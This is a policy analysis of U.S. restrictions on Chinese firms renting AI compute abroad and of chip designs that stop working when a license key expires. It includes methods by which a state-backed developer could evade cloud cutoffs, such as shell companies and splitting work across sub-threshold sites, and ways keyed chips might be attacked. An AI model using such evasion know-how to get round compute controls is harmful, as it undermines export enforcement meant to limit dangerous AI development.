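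A separate part of the rule now requires an export license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. The requirement applies regardless of who the data center's customers are. Companies based in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments, so American cloud companies can keep building data centers in these countries. Japan is not on the list, but Tencent's Japanese provider still has to respect the limit on serving Chinese customers.

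The requirement for data centers exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products for shoppers and videos for social media users. BIS says these do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could be hard to enforce because ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba all run very large recommender systems, and the same chips can also train language models. A provider would have to look at what its customer is running to know whether the exemption still applies, and most providers say they don't look.

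### The first weeks

Chinese companies had some warning. The United States was already considering limits on overseas data centers in August (Wang, 2026, *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers*), and by November 12 Reuters was reporting that Chinese companies were scrambling for computing capacity abroad. They may have been trying to secure it before the rule, though demand was growing fast anyway.

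The companies reacted within days. On November 18 Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and that a future version of the company's Hunyuan model could take longer to develop. ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) quotes Lau as saying that everyone had less advanced compute, no matter when they had started leasing abroad. A day later Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term target for data centers. Alibaba was not short of money for chips, as it had just reported a 60 percent rise in quarterly capital spending, to 50.5 billion yuan ($7.6 billion).

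Lenders and suppliers also reacted. Kok and colleagues reported on November 25 that bankers had stopped work on a proposed $480 million loan to buy Nvidia chips for a Malaysian data center that would serve ByteDance. By then, some of Nvidia's server partners had suspended deliveries to Southeast Asia.

The paused loan and the suspended deliveries have happened, and both concern capacity that nobody had installed yet, but Tencent and Alibaba were telling investors what they expected. Their statements deserve some weight because a listed company rarely volunteers bad news about its products, though a general shortage is also a convenient explanation for a late model. Neither Kok and colleagues nor ABC News describes a provider closing an account or a training run that had to stop. With the deadline for existing services still more than two months away in early December, it is too soon to expect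 many such cases.

Analysts mostly forecast a slowdown. Benjamin Ho of Maybank, a Malaysian bank, expects Chinese companies to release new models much less often, and the effect to grow over the coming months. Ho thinks Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba will cope best because they invested early in data centers at home. Start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax are the most exposed, since they would have to rent from those rivals. The experts in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) also expect the restrictions to reduce access to chips in the short term.

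Ho's distinction matters for a state-backed developer. A start-up that loses its rented chips may be unable to rent others, but a government can tell a domestic cloud company to provide computing capacity to a developer it wants to save. Other Chinese customers then have less capacity available to them.

### How much rented compute is at stake

Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, projected that Chinese companies could reach about 1 million H100-equivalents of compute through overseas data centers at the end of 2026. It projected 2.8 million at the end of 2027, which could be about a third of China's AI compute. Sigrid Wang, an analyst at Hutong Research, puts the present share at about 30 percent.

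If 1 million H100-equivalents of rented compute is 30 percent of the total, Chinese companies have about 3.3 million in all, at home and abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated about 2.7 million by adding up chip shipments, smuggling, domestic production and Western cloud services. A companion piece estimated demand instead, by counting the work that Chinese AI companies do, and got 2.8 million, though its author admits to a good deal of guesswork. These totals are close enough to suggest that the estimate for rented compute is of the right order of magnitude, but they don't confirm it, because each includes a guess about cloud compute.

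The projection for 2027 is less certain, because data centers open late and some planned capacity would have gone to other customers. It covers capacity that Chinese companies could use under the old rules, and it implies that their total would grow to around 8.4 million in a year.

Analysts have to estimate rented compute indirectly, because cloud companies don't publish what each customer uses. For example, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that American chip companies sold from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services leaves about 16 million, and subtracting the compute set aside for leading American AI developers leaves about 9 million that anyone could rent. This is a ceiling on what Chinese companies might be using, and estimating the actual amount requires evidence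 about particular deals.

If the projection is roughly right, about 1.8 million of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents were not yet available to rent when the rule took effect. The rule's largest effect may therefore be to prevent new data centers from being built for Chinese customers, which would also explain why banks and server makers reacted before anyone reported a closed account. The hypothetical developer would likewise lose its plans for expansion abroad first and its 40,000 chips some months later.

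### Ways around a cloud cutoff

A provider can cut off a developer only if it knows which accounts the developer uses. Tan notes that a renter can hide behind shell companies and disguise its location with a virtual private network. The usual remedy is a "know your customer" check, like those banks use. The new rule requires data centers and chip exporters to look into their customers' direct and indirect owners. BIS's earlier rule on H200 sales, from January 2026, similarly required applicants to describe how the buyer would screen out unauthorized remote users, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

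Cloud providers would do most of the customer checks themselves, since BIS already struggles to enforce its controls on hardware, but they earn money from the customers they are supposed to turn away. Large rentals are easier to detect than small ones. A shell company that rents 500 chips looks like any other start-up, but renting 40,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $1.4 billion at the price Tencent paid in Japan, and banks will usually want to know who is behind a contract of that size.

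The developer could instead spread its work over many providers. About 53 sites with 760 H100s each would replace its 40,000 rented chips without any site crossing the threshold, provided that the sites had no other Chinese customers. These chips would be less than half a percent of the compute available to rent, so finding enough should not be hard. Using them together to train one large model would be hard, because that needs fast links between chips, and sites joined for that purpose would arguably count as linked data centers. But the developer could easily divide smaller experiments and inference among the sites, and reserve its own chips at home for the large training run.

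A Chinese company that loses its rented chips in Malaysia could also try to rent some in Texas, because export law does not cover chips sold for use in the United States. Tan warned in May 2026 that restricting only foreign data centers would encourage this. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would close the gap by redefining exports to include remote access. BIS could then require export licenses for cloud services in the United States and abroad, and punish companies that ignored the requirement. The House of Representatives passed a version in 2024 that stalled in the Senate, and had passed a revised version by May 2026.

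If the United States were among the enforcing states, the developer would be unwise to move to American data centers. American officials have more power over a server in Texas than over one in Malaysia, and the president could impose financial sanctions forbidding American companies to do business with the developer. If the United States did not take part, the other governments could not close the developer's accounts at those data centers.

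Governments that host the data centers stand to lose revenue and investment, and they may resent American rules for facilities on their own soil. A host government friendly to the developer's government could order a local provider to keep the account open. Outsiders could then do little about the chips already there, just as they could do little about chips in the developer's own country.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has therefore threatened the host states themselves with import restrictions, new export license requirements and a lower status in the American export control system if they tolerate evasion. Malaysia has good reason to take this threat seriously because its data center industry depends on American chips. Tan says such pressure might drive Southeast Asian data centers toward Chinese chips, though Chinese suppliers have very few to export for now.

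Even a perfect cutoff would stop only the developer's own use of the rented chips. If the developer has published a model's weights, any data center can run the model for its own customers. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services already help Chinese models spread this way.

### Acting early or holding the threat in reserve

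Critics of cloud controls have argued that the United States should keep the threat of a cutoff in reserve. Cutting off rented compute could slow Chinese AI quickly in an emergency, but as Tan summarizes the argument, "the administration can pull this lever only once". After a cutoff, Chinese companies would invest in domestic chips, so a second threat would be much weaker.

A government can restore access to rented computing and withdraw it again, as the United States did with chip sales, and case-by-case review makes this easy. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes a choice between bargaining with China over the controls and enforcing them strictly, and considers a middle path more likely than either. Bargaining would mean using access as leverage several times. But a government can surprise a company only once, because a company that has lost its rented chips will keep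 a reserve elsewhere.

One reason to wait is that a later cutoff could remove more compute. If Chinese companies had gone on to rent 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, a cutoff then would have removed nearly three times as much compute as one a year earlier. But the companies would have spent that year training models on the chips, and they would have kept the models after the cutoff. More banks and host governments would also have had money tied up in long contracts, which would have given them a reason to oppose the cutoff. The argument for waiting is strongest if the renter does little harm in the meantime.

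Leaving cloud accounts open can also produce intelligence. American law lets the government collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad. The providers could technically monitor what their customers run, although they generally say they do not. Tan leaves open how valuable this intelligence would be. It is probably least valuable in third countries, where Chinese companies rent the most compute, often from non-American providers. Open accounts do not by themselves show what customers are doing. According to ChinaTalk, the United States cannot know how much compute China uses, or for what, without customer checks at every kind of cloud provider.

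Supporters of early action argue that it makes little sense to stop a chip at the border and then let the same company use it over the internet. They also argue that rented compute weakens every other form of pressure, because a government whose companies can rent the best chips has less reason to make concessions to buy slightly worse ones. On this view, a cloud cutoff strengthens a ban on shipments. This fits the invented case, where the two together delay the training run by much more than the cloud cutoff alone.

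Early action invites retaliation. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026), and China had restricted rare earth exports in response to an earlier extension of U.S. controls.

Unlike the United States, an international regime would have no reason to cut off a developer that followed the rules, so it would save a cutoff for when it revoked a developer's license. The threat would be strongest if developers rented much of their compute in countries willing to enforce the revocation. A developer that planned to break the rules would move its work home first, but customer checks might reveal the move, and a sudden departure from foreign clouds would give inspectors a reason to visit.

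The November rule makes such an arrangement harder to set up with China. It applies to every large Chinese customer, so a Chinese company cannot keep its access by behaving well. Companies that have just learned this will be slow to put a large share of their compute abroad again, even if a future regime promises not to cut off licensed developers.

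## Can a chip be built to stop working when its license key expires?

A cloud company can cut off a customer because it holds the machines. License keys would give outsiders similar power over chips in the developer's own country. The issuer would only have to stop sending keys, and each chip would shut down or slow down once its last key expired.

Ordering the chips to stop would be much less reliable, because the developer controls every connection into its data center and could block the message. For this reason, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, consider an expiring permission the only reliable form of remote off-switch. A developer that blocked messages would also block the next key, which its chips need to keep running. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that the key could even arrive on physical media, such as a storage drive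 carried into the building.

### How a chip checks its key

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a deliberately minimal version of offline licensing that changes only a chip's firmware, so it might work on chips that companies already own.

Every chip needs a device number that is very hard to alter. The owner reads the numbers off its chips and sends them to the issuer, by email if necessary. For each chip, the issuer writes a key, which is a small file containing the device number, the key's own serial number and the amount of use it allows. The key works only on that chip, so the developer cannot unlock thousands of chips with one key.

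The issuer signs the license key file with a secret number. The chip holds a matching public number, which can be used to check a signature but not to produce one. If the owner edits the file to raise the allowance, the signature no longer matches and the chip rejects the file.

The public number is stored in the firmware, and an owner who could replace it could sign their own license keys. Secure boot, a common security feature, is meant to prevent this by letting the chip start only if the manufacturer has signed its firmware. Another common feature, rollback protection, is meant to keep the owner from reinstalling an older version that doesn't require keys.

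Once the chip accepts a key, it adds the key's allowance to a meter, which counts down as the chip runs. Petrie's meter counts clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor. The example key in the paper allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. A current AI chip runs at a little under two billion cycles a second, so the key would last about a week. A 30-day key would need roughly 4.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> cycles.

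*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists clock cycles, energy, arithmetic operations, data moved to memory and ordinary time as possible limits for a license key. Ordinary time would suit a revocation best because every key would expire on a known date, but the chip would then need a clock that its owner cannot stop or reset. A key that expires after a set number of cycles limits only how much work the chip can do, so the owner could leave some chips switched off and use their keys months later.

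The chip also has to reject keys it has already used. In Petrie's design, it accepts a key only if the key's serial number is higher than any it has accepted before, and it records the latest number in memory that can only count upward. A chip without such memory could generate a long random number whenever it needs a key. The issuer would sign that number, and the chip would accept only a key that matches it.

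A developer that expects to lose its license might stockpile valid keys. Petrie suggests that the issuer should require a signed report from each chip showing that it has used its earlier keys before issuing more. The issuer's secret also needs protection, because anyone who stole it could make unlimited keys. The firmware paper proposes that several regulators sign each key. In *Embedded Off-Switches*, Petrie adds that different batches of chips could rely on different secrets, which would limit the damage from one theft.

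### What happens when the key runs out

In the firmware design, the chip stops computing altogether until it receives a new key. In 2024, Kulp and colleagues at the American research organization RAND proposed a milder version, which Ansari describes as slowing the chip to 1 percent of its normal performance. An accidental lapse would probably be easier to handle under this version, since the machine would still respond to its operator.

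For a large fleet, though, 1 percent still matters. The hypothetical developer's 100,000 chips would keep the computing power of 1,000, enough for a training run that the draft treaty prohibits. States that wanted to halt all the developer's work would need chips that stop completely.

The RAND report compares its scheme to Intel On Demand, under which Intel sold server processors with some built-in accelerators switched off. Customers could activate them with a single payment or pay according to use. The product shows that a large chipmaker can sell hardware whose functions depend on a license. It is weaker evidence that a license can shut down a whole chip, because a customer who didn't pay still had a working processor. Cheating would also have gained that customer only an extra feature, while a state-backed developer that defeated the cutoff could regain the use of chips worth more than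 a billion dollars.

Intel's customers did not much like the idea. Critics objected to paying again for circuits in a processor they had already bought, and Tom's Hardware doubts that the product ever became popular. Intel archived its supporting code in November 2025, and TechSpot concludes that the company has no plans to develop it further.

Petrie and colleagues suggest that an expired chip could instead fall back on a short list of permitted uses. It might still work in a cluster too small to be dangerous, or run a specific model the authorities had approved. A hospital relying on the developer's model could then keep using it while training stopped. The list would have to be correct from the start, because the owner of an expired chip has little reason to install a correction that removes permissions.

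### Firmware designs and hardware designs

The main advantage of firmware is that it can be developed and installed quickly. In 2024 Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six, and that companies could install the finished system on new and existing chips within a year. Nvidia mentions secure boot and rollback protection in its H100 documentation. Rollback protection requires some secure memory, so the H100 appears to have the essential features, although Petrie could not tell how much of that memory is free.

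Nvidia would have to cooperate, since only the manufacturer can sign new firmware, and owners would have to install it. Petrie suggests making the update a condition for keeping a warranty or for easy approval of future chip purchases. Those incentives would stop working after a revocation, when the developer no longer expects repairs or deliveries.

Firmware also relies on whatever physical protection a chip already has. Petrie acknowledges that someone with the right equipment could defeat that protection, but expects this to be expensive and hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

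CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes a hardened security module on every high-performance AI chip for data centers. The module would block the chip unless both its firmware and its key were up to date. CNAS finds that much of the required technology is already in wide use. iPhones use similar mechanisms to keep out unauthorized apps, and Google uses them to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers. The RAND proposal also builds on existing hardware, the counters that track the H100's operations. Ansari considers those counters the weakest basis for enforcement because Nvidia designed them for debugging and firmware can access them.

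*Embedded Off-Switches* proposes spreading the check across the whole chip. Thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, would each check their own keys and control an essential function, such as part of the chip's addition or data routing. If a block's allowance ran out, that function would stop and the chip's results would become useless. Petrie estimates that one block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use about 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100.

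The most ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), seals the AI chip and its memory in an enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in or out. Besides checking keys, this guarantee processor could enforce detailed rules, such as a limit on the size of a training run. Revocation requires only the expiring key, so most of that capability would be unnecessary here. The enclosure is more useful, because it could respond to an attempt to open it by erasing the secrets inside and permanently disabling the chip.

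| Design | Could it run on existing chips? | Estimated development time | Resistance to physical tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware update | Possibly, including the H100 | 3 to 12 months | Limited to what the chip already has |
| Security module | No | 18 months to 4 years | Better, and improving with each generation |
| Embedded security blocks | No | Years | Strong on paper |
| Guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure | Some versions could be added later | 1 to 4 years to add to leading chip designs | Strong if the enclosure works |

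Even after chips that require a license key are developed, they would take years to displace older ones. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that older chips remain useful for frontier work for 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new generation comes out. Adding the time needed to change the designs gives a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers had started in December 2026, keyed chips would have displaced the others between the second half of 2030 and late 2034.

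Retrofitting chips could shorten the timeline. Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing the component that connects a chip to its network with one that another company might be able to build without Nvidia. But a part added later is easier to remove, unless an enclosure protects it.

### What engineers had built by late 2026

In April 2026 Ansari rated hardware off-switches as "requires R&D", a category for mechanisms that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. That month a Princeton senior thesis, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani 2026), described a kill switch for TinyGPU and VortexGPU, two designs for graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of processor that Nvidia sells for AI. The switch disables or slows the processor when it recognizes a 64-byte coded message, and it ignores repeats of old messages. It takes up less than a millionth of a GPU's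 area.

Forzani verified the switch in a detailed description of the circuit, before any chip was made. Unlike a chip that stops when its license key expires, the processor keeps running until it receives a message to stop. That suits an operator who wants to stop a misbehaving AI system on its own machines, but a state-backed developer would block the message.

FlexHEG has reached the stage of an early prototype, which its supporters demonstrated in November 2024. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* reports about $4 million in funding that month, but finds that the devices are not ready to deploy and that no flexHEG projects are active. Petrie and Aarne had targeted 2027 for large-scale use, so that the devices could go into the big data centers planned for the late 2020s.

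Military buyers want some of the same protections. A fact sheet from MMEC (2026), an American microelectronics consortium, describes a project to prototype a secure GPU module for use in the field and says such equipment needs security "significantly beyond what is commercially supportable". The module would protect the owner's computing from outside interference, while a license key has to protect the chip against its owner. Both require hardware that resists a capable opponent who can get hold of it.

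The commercial debate has mostly been about location. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require a way to track advanced chips through inspections, company statements or signals from the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called these requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said in November that Nvidia representatives had privately told him tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this.

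Senators were considering the Chip Security Act that month for inclusion in the annual defense act. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on December 3 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed cleared three chip-export bills to join the defense act. Even if the Chip Security Act is one of them, the location signal it would require does not switch a chip off. But location reporting and offline licensing both need a chip to have an identity that its owner cannot copy to another chip, so a law about location could put part of what license keys need into ordinary chips.

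### How long a key should last

The shorter the license period, the sooner a revocation takes effect. The table below assumes that 40,000 H100s all received new keys just before the issuer stopped sending them, that the chips ran at the speed used in the earlier examples, and that a chip lasts five years.

| License period | Keys per chip over five years | Most work the chips could do after the revocation |
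|---|---|---|
| 1 day | About 1,830 | 3.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations |
| 7 days | About 260 | 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 30 days | About 60 | 1.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 90 days | About 20 | 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 1 year | 5 | 1.2 × 10<sup>27</sup> |

Even with one-year keys, these chips could perform only about an eighth of the 10<sup>28</sup> operations needed for the illustrative next-generation model before the keys expired. If the enforcing states only want to prevent that run, how long each key lasts matters much less than how many chips need keys. The key's duration matters more if they fear a smaller run that the developer could finish quickly. A developer close to finishing a dangerous model might need only a few more weeks, and a 30-day key could give it that time.

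If keys lasted only a day, every customer would depend on the issuer to renew them without interruption. If a cyberattack or a broken cable stopped renewals, law-abiding companies would lose the use of their chips by the next day. Petrie's embedded off-switch paper therefore recommends keys that last several days, with satellite links or physical delivery as a backup. An attacker who destroyed every copy of the issuer's secret would disable the chips permanently, so the issuer would need to keep copies in several places.

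Renewal also creates work, because in the embedded design every security block needs its own key. Petrie calculates that a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, renewed twice a day, would need two billion keys a day. Computers can handle that, but each chip also has to send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers per renewal. For 40,000 chips, that is 400 megabytes per renewal, a worrying amount for a developer that has cut its data center off from the internet to keep secrets from leaking.

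Existing chips may not support license keys that expire after short periods. Petrie's firmware design could record used keys in tiny fuses, which a chip can blow only once. Current chips may have tens or hundreds of spare fuses, according to a guess in the 2024 paper. If each key uses one fuse, a chip with 100 spare fuses could accept 100 keys. For the chip to work for five years, each key would have to last at least 18 days on average, or about 36 days with 50 spare fuses.

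An issuer can vary how long keys last from one developer to another and over time. Petrie and colleagues propose that flexHEG devices stop unless they receive a firmware update every three months or so, and that the interval could be shortened or lengthened as circumstances change. Similarly, a developer in good standing might receive 90-day license keys, then seven-day keys once inspectors began to suspect it. The shorter period would take effect only after the existing keys had expired, so the issuer would have to act at the first signs of trouble.

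### When only some chips need keys

For years after manufacturers introduced keyed chips, a developer would have both keyed and unkeyed ones. Suppose 40,000 of the hypothetical developer's 100,000 domestic chips need a new key every 30 days and the rest need none. All the chips are equally fast, and a chip whose key has expired runs at 1 percent of its normal speed. Once the keys expired, the 40,000 keyed chips would do the work of 400, leaving the developer with the computing power of about 60,400 chips.

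If the keys' renewal dates were spread evenly over the month, the decline would be gradual, with the fleet losing the equivalent of 1,320 chips a day for 30 days. The illustrative training run of 10<sup>28</sup> operations would then take 5.3 years on the remaining computing power, compared with 3.2 years on the full fleet. Making the chips stop completely on expiry would change little, since it would remove only the equivalent of the last 400 chips.

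The result changes sharply as keyed chips replace old ones. The next table assumes that the developer swaps 20,000 old chips for keyed ones each year and that the enforcing states wait before acting.

| Years of replacement | Chips without keys | Chips with keys | Power left after expiry | Time for the 10<sup>28</sup> run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60,000 | 40,000 | 60,400 chips | 5.3 years |
| 1 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 40,600 chips | 7.9 years |
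| 2 | 20,000 | 80,000 | 20,800 chips | 15 years |
| 3 | 0 | 100,000 | 1,000 chips | 320 years |

Most of the delay comes from replacing the last old chips. Even in the bottom row, the developer would have to power and cool 100,000 machines to do the work of 1,000.

Adding keyed chips without removing old ones would achieve much less. If the developer kept all 100,000 chips and added a year's delivery of 60,000 keyed ones, it would own 160,000. After expiry it would still have the computing power of 61,000 chips, slightly more than in the original example. A developer that foresaw a revocation would therefore keep its old chips running as long as it could. An exporting state could respond by demanding an old chip in return for each new one.

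Newer chips are also faster, which makes the loss look larger than it is. If the 40,000 keyed chips were B200s, each worth 2.3 H100s, the fleet would start with 152,000 H100-equivalents. Expiry would cut that by 60 percent, compared with 40 percent when all the chips were alike, but the developer would still have about 60,900 H100-equivalents, almost the same as in the earlier case. Faster keyed chips widen the gap between the developer and its licensed competitors, but how much work the developer can still do depends almost entirely on the chips that never needed keys.

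### A government with laboratories and the chips in hand

These calculations assume that chips stay locked after their license keys expire. But the developer's government has the chips in its own buildings, employs skilled engineers and can spend years trying to unlock them.

CNAS distinguishes three kinds of attackers by how much they will spend and whether they mind being caught. The least determined spend little and are very afraid of discovery. Covert and open attackers both spend heavily, but only covert attackers care about staying hidden. A government that publicly refuses to close a developer is an open attacker once the keys expire, though it may have been a covert one for years before.

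CNAS suggests first making chips tamper-evident, so that any attempt to interfere with one leaves a permanent trace. Ansari argues that international agreements should aim for this standard, much as nuclear inspectors do, rather than for chips that nobody can break into. The standard makes sense as long as the developer wants to keep its developer license. An inspector who found a damaged chip could report it, and the issuer could withhold keys from the whole site. After the revocation, inspectors would probably have no access, and the government would already have accepted the consequences of being caught. Traces of tampering would then have little effect, and only hardware that resisted the attack would help.

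Much would also depend on whether the laboratory had to unlock chips one at a time. If a team needed a day for each chip and the government had 40 teams, unlocking all 40,000 keyed chips would take 1,000 days, and by then better chips would be on sale elsewhere. If the teams had unlocked a quarter of the keyed chips, the fleet would have the power of 70,300 chips instead of 60,400. But if the laboratory found a flaw it could exploit with a file, it could unlock all the keyed chips almost at once.

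The embedded off-switch is designed to force attackers to use the slower kind of attack. An attacker normally needs only one weakness, but here it would have to defeat most of the thousands of blocks on every chip without damaging the surrounding circuits. The blocks store only the public number, so they hold no secret that would help an attacker forge keys.

In that paper, however, Petrie mainly defends against a secret private project with a billion dollars, and calls protection against a state the "ambitious" goal. A state may know of unpublished weaknesses in the mathematics behind the signatures, or may have helped make the chips. Petrie proposes mixing blocks that rely on different mathematics, and having auditors take apart a sample of finished chips to look for unauthorized changes. These precautions are sensible, but the public numbers are wired into the chip, so if someone broke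 one of the signature methods, nobody could replace it in chips the developer already had.

Experience with commercial security hardware is not encouraging. Ansari notes that researchers repeatedly found vulnerabilities in Intel's SGX, a feature designed to protect data even from a computer's owner. O'Gara and colleagues add that much of the research on tampering concerns small devices such as smart cards. An AI chip, by contrast, draws hundreds of watts, so its enclosure must release a lot of heat without becoming easier to open.

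An enclosure must also avoid false alarms. If each enclosure raised one false alarm every hundred years, 40,000 enclosures would still produce about 400 a year. If every alarm destroyed a chip, honest customers would lose 1 percent of their chips a year, so manufacturers would be tempted to make the sensors less sensitive.

O'Gara and colleagues hope that new generations of chips will limit the damage from successful attacks, because each generation can fix the flaws of the one before and force attackers to start again. A cutoff removes part of this advantage. The developer receives no newer chips, so the laboratory can keep attacking the last generation it obtained, and the enforcing states cannot install repairs. They could only make sure that every chip had the latest firmware on the day they stopped renewing its keys.

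Testing could reveal some weaknesses beforehand. CNAS recommends prizes for people who find flaws in existing chips, and would allow exports to riskier countries only as the protections were shown to work elsewhere. Prizes would probably expose the flaws that a clever university group could find, but a state that discovered a more serious one would have good reason to keep it secret until its developer's keys expired.

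## Would a state rely on chips that others can switch off?

Outsiders can use license keys to control a developer only if its government let keyed chips into the country before the dispute began. A government that expects to defy a revocation has an obvious reason to keep such chips out, so the governments most willing to install them would tend to be those that never meant to defy a revocation.

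Suppose the hypothetical developer has 100,000 chips that work without license keys, and suppliers say that its next yearly delivery of 60,000 will need them. If the government refuses the delivery, the developer gets no new chips, just as it would under an embargo. If the government accepts and the regime later revokes the developer license, the new chips stop working and the developer is back to 100,000. On compute alone, accepting is better, because the developer can use the extra chips until then.

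The government may still refuse these chips, because it suspects that they have other, undeclared functions, or because it fears growing dependent on them and neglecting its own chip industry. It could limit the second risk by using keyed chips for work it could do without, such as serving customers, and training its frontier models on its old chips. The enforcing states could then switch off many chips without interrupting the frontier training they are worried about.

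### The dispute over the H20

China has already reacted to the possibility of an off-switch. In July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors (hidden ways into a device) in the H20, Nvidia's weaker chip for China. It offered no public evidence of them. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* suggests that the Chip Security Act, an American bill on tracking chips, had fueled the concern. According to Vietnam Star, Chinese officials warned Nvidia against tracking features as well as "potential backdoors and vulnerabilities".

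Nvidia replied in August that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). It was also answering Americans who wanted such switches in exported chips.

Beijing may not have believed its own accusation. It wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and a security scare helps with that. It later kept most H200s out for the sake of independence, without raising such a scare. Either way, if a bill about location prompted a summons, a chip openly designed to stop working without a foreign signature would presumably meet stronger resistance.

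### Nvidia's objections and the replies to them

Nvidia argues that there is "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor", because a way to disable a chip is a security weakness that hackers will eventually find, whoever it was built for.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, an American policy group, makes this argument at more length. American and allied governments, hospitals and power companies use the same chips that Nvidia exports, so an enemy who learned to trigger the switch could disable their chips too. People could die if the systems that depend on the chips had no safe way to shut down. A flaw might remain in old chips long after it was fixed in new ones. The Center says the offline licensing that RAND proposed in 2024 could become a backdoor for malicious actors.

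The Center's main precedent is the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in access for the government. The next year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a serious design flaw that let users keep the encryption and shut the government out. The Center wrongly describes the flaw as one that let unauthorized people in. Political support collapsed, and only one commercial phone ever included the chip. The actual flaw makes the chip an even more discouraging precedent for license keys, because the people subject to the control could defeat it.

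Supporters of chip tracking have answered most of these points. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* argues that location software would have no hidden functions, could not read the owner's data, and could not slow or stop the chip. It also opposes kill switches. This is a good defense of location checks, but it concedes the objection to license keys, which are designed to stop the chip.

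A better defense of keys is that an expiring permission needs no channel for a stop command, so hackers who broke into a data center could not order the chips to shut down. If they stole the issuer's secret, they could forge keys and keep chips running, which would weaken enforcement of the license but would not harm a hospital that depends on the chips. They could cause a shutdown only by blocking renewals until the keys ran out, and keys that last weeks give everyone time to notice. Nvidia's complaint about secret backdoors also does not apply to a published design. But this defense covers only the key itself. Any added circuit or firmware can contain mistakes, and a foreign buyer has to trust that the maker has published everything.

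Nvidia could also lose sales. According to Transformer, the company objects to both tracking and backdoors because it fears that overseas customers will stop trusting it. The Center adds that extra components would use power and slow the chips slightly, and that buyers might turn to Chinese suppliers.

The Action Fund replies that tracking would allow more sales. A government that could check where chips go could allow free sales to trusted buyers, instead of having to choose between restricting whole regions and tolerating smugglers. The argument also applies to license keys, perhaps more strongly, because a seller who can stop a chip later takes less risk in selling it. How much this persuades buyers depends on what else they can buy. Malaysian data centers cannot get Chinese chips in any quantity, so Nvidia would probably lose little business there. But China makes its own chips and has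 already shown that it will accept a shortage.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version lets the Commerce Department choose how companies must verify where exported chips are, and gives the department a year to impose a method.

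The method that supporters mention most relies on network delay. A server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which returns a signed reply that identifies it. No signal travels faster than light, so the round-trip time puts an upper limit on the chip's distance. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometers from Kuala Lumpur, so a round trip between a server in Kuala Lumpur and a chip in Shenzhen would take at least 17 milliseconds. If the reply arrives in 5, the chip is not in Shenzhen. Dorsey (2026) points out in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that a cheat can only add delay, which makes the chip look farther away.

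This check gives only a chip's approximate location. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate that it is accurate to about 20 miles at best, and a warning that a capable adversary might still fake the location. The check also cannot show who is using the chip. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law notes that a server in Singapore might belong to Google or to a Chinese shell company.

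The Action Fund says that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the clause it quotes only says that nobody may read the act as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A manufacturer could still add a kill switch voluntarily, and Congress could require one in another law. The Senate's original text required the Commerce and Defense Departments to study ways of changing how illicitly acquired chips work, which would include disabling them. In the House committee's version, a second stage would give officials two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them. If the act became law in December 2026, a stronger requirement might not come until the end of 2030.

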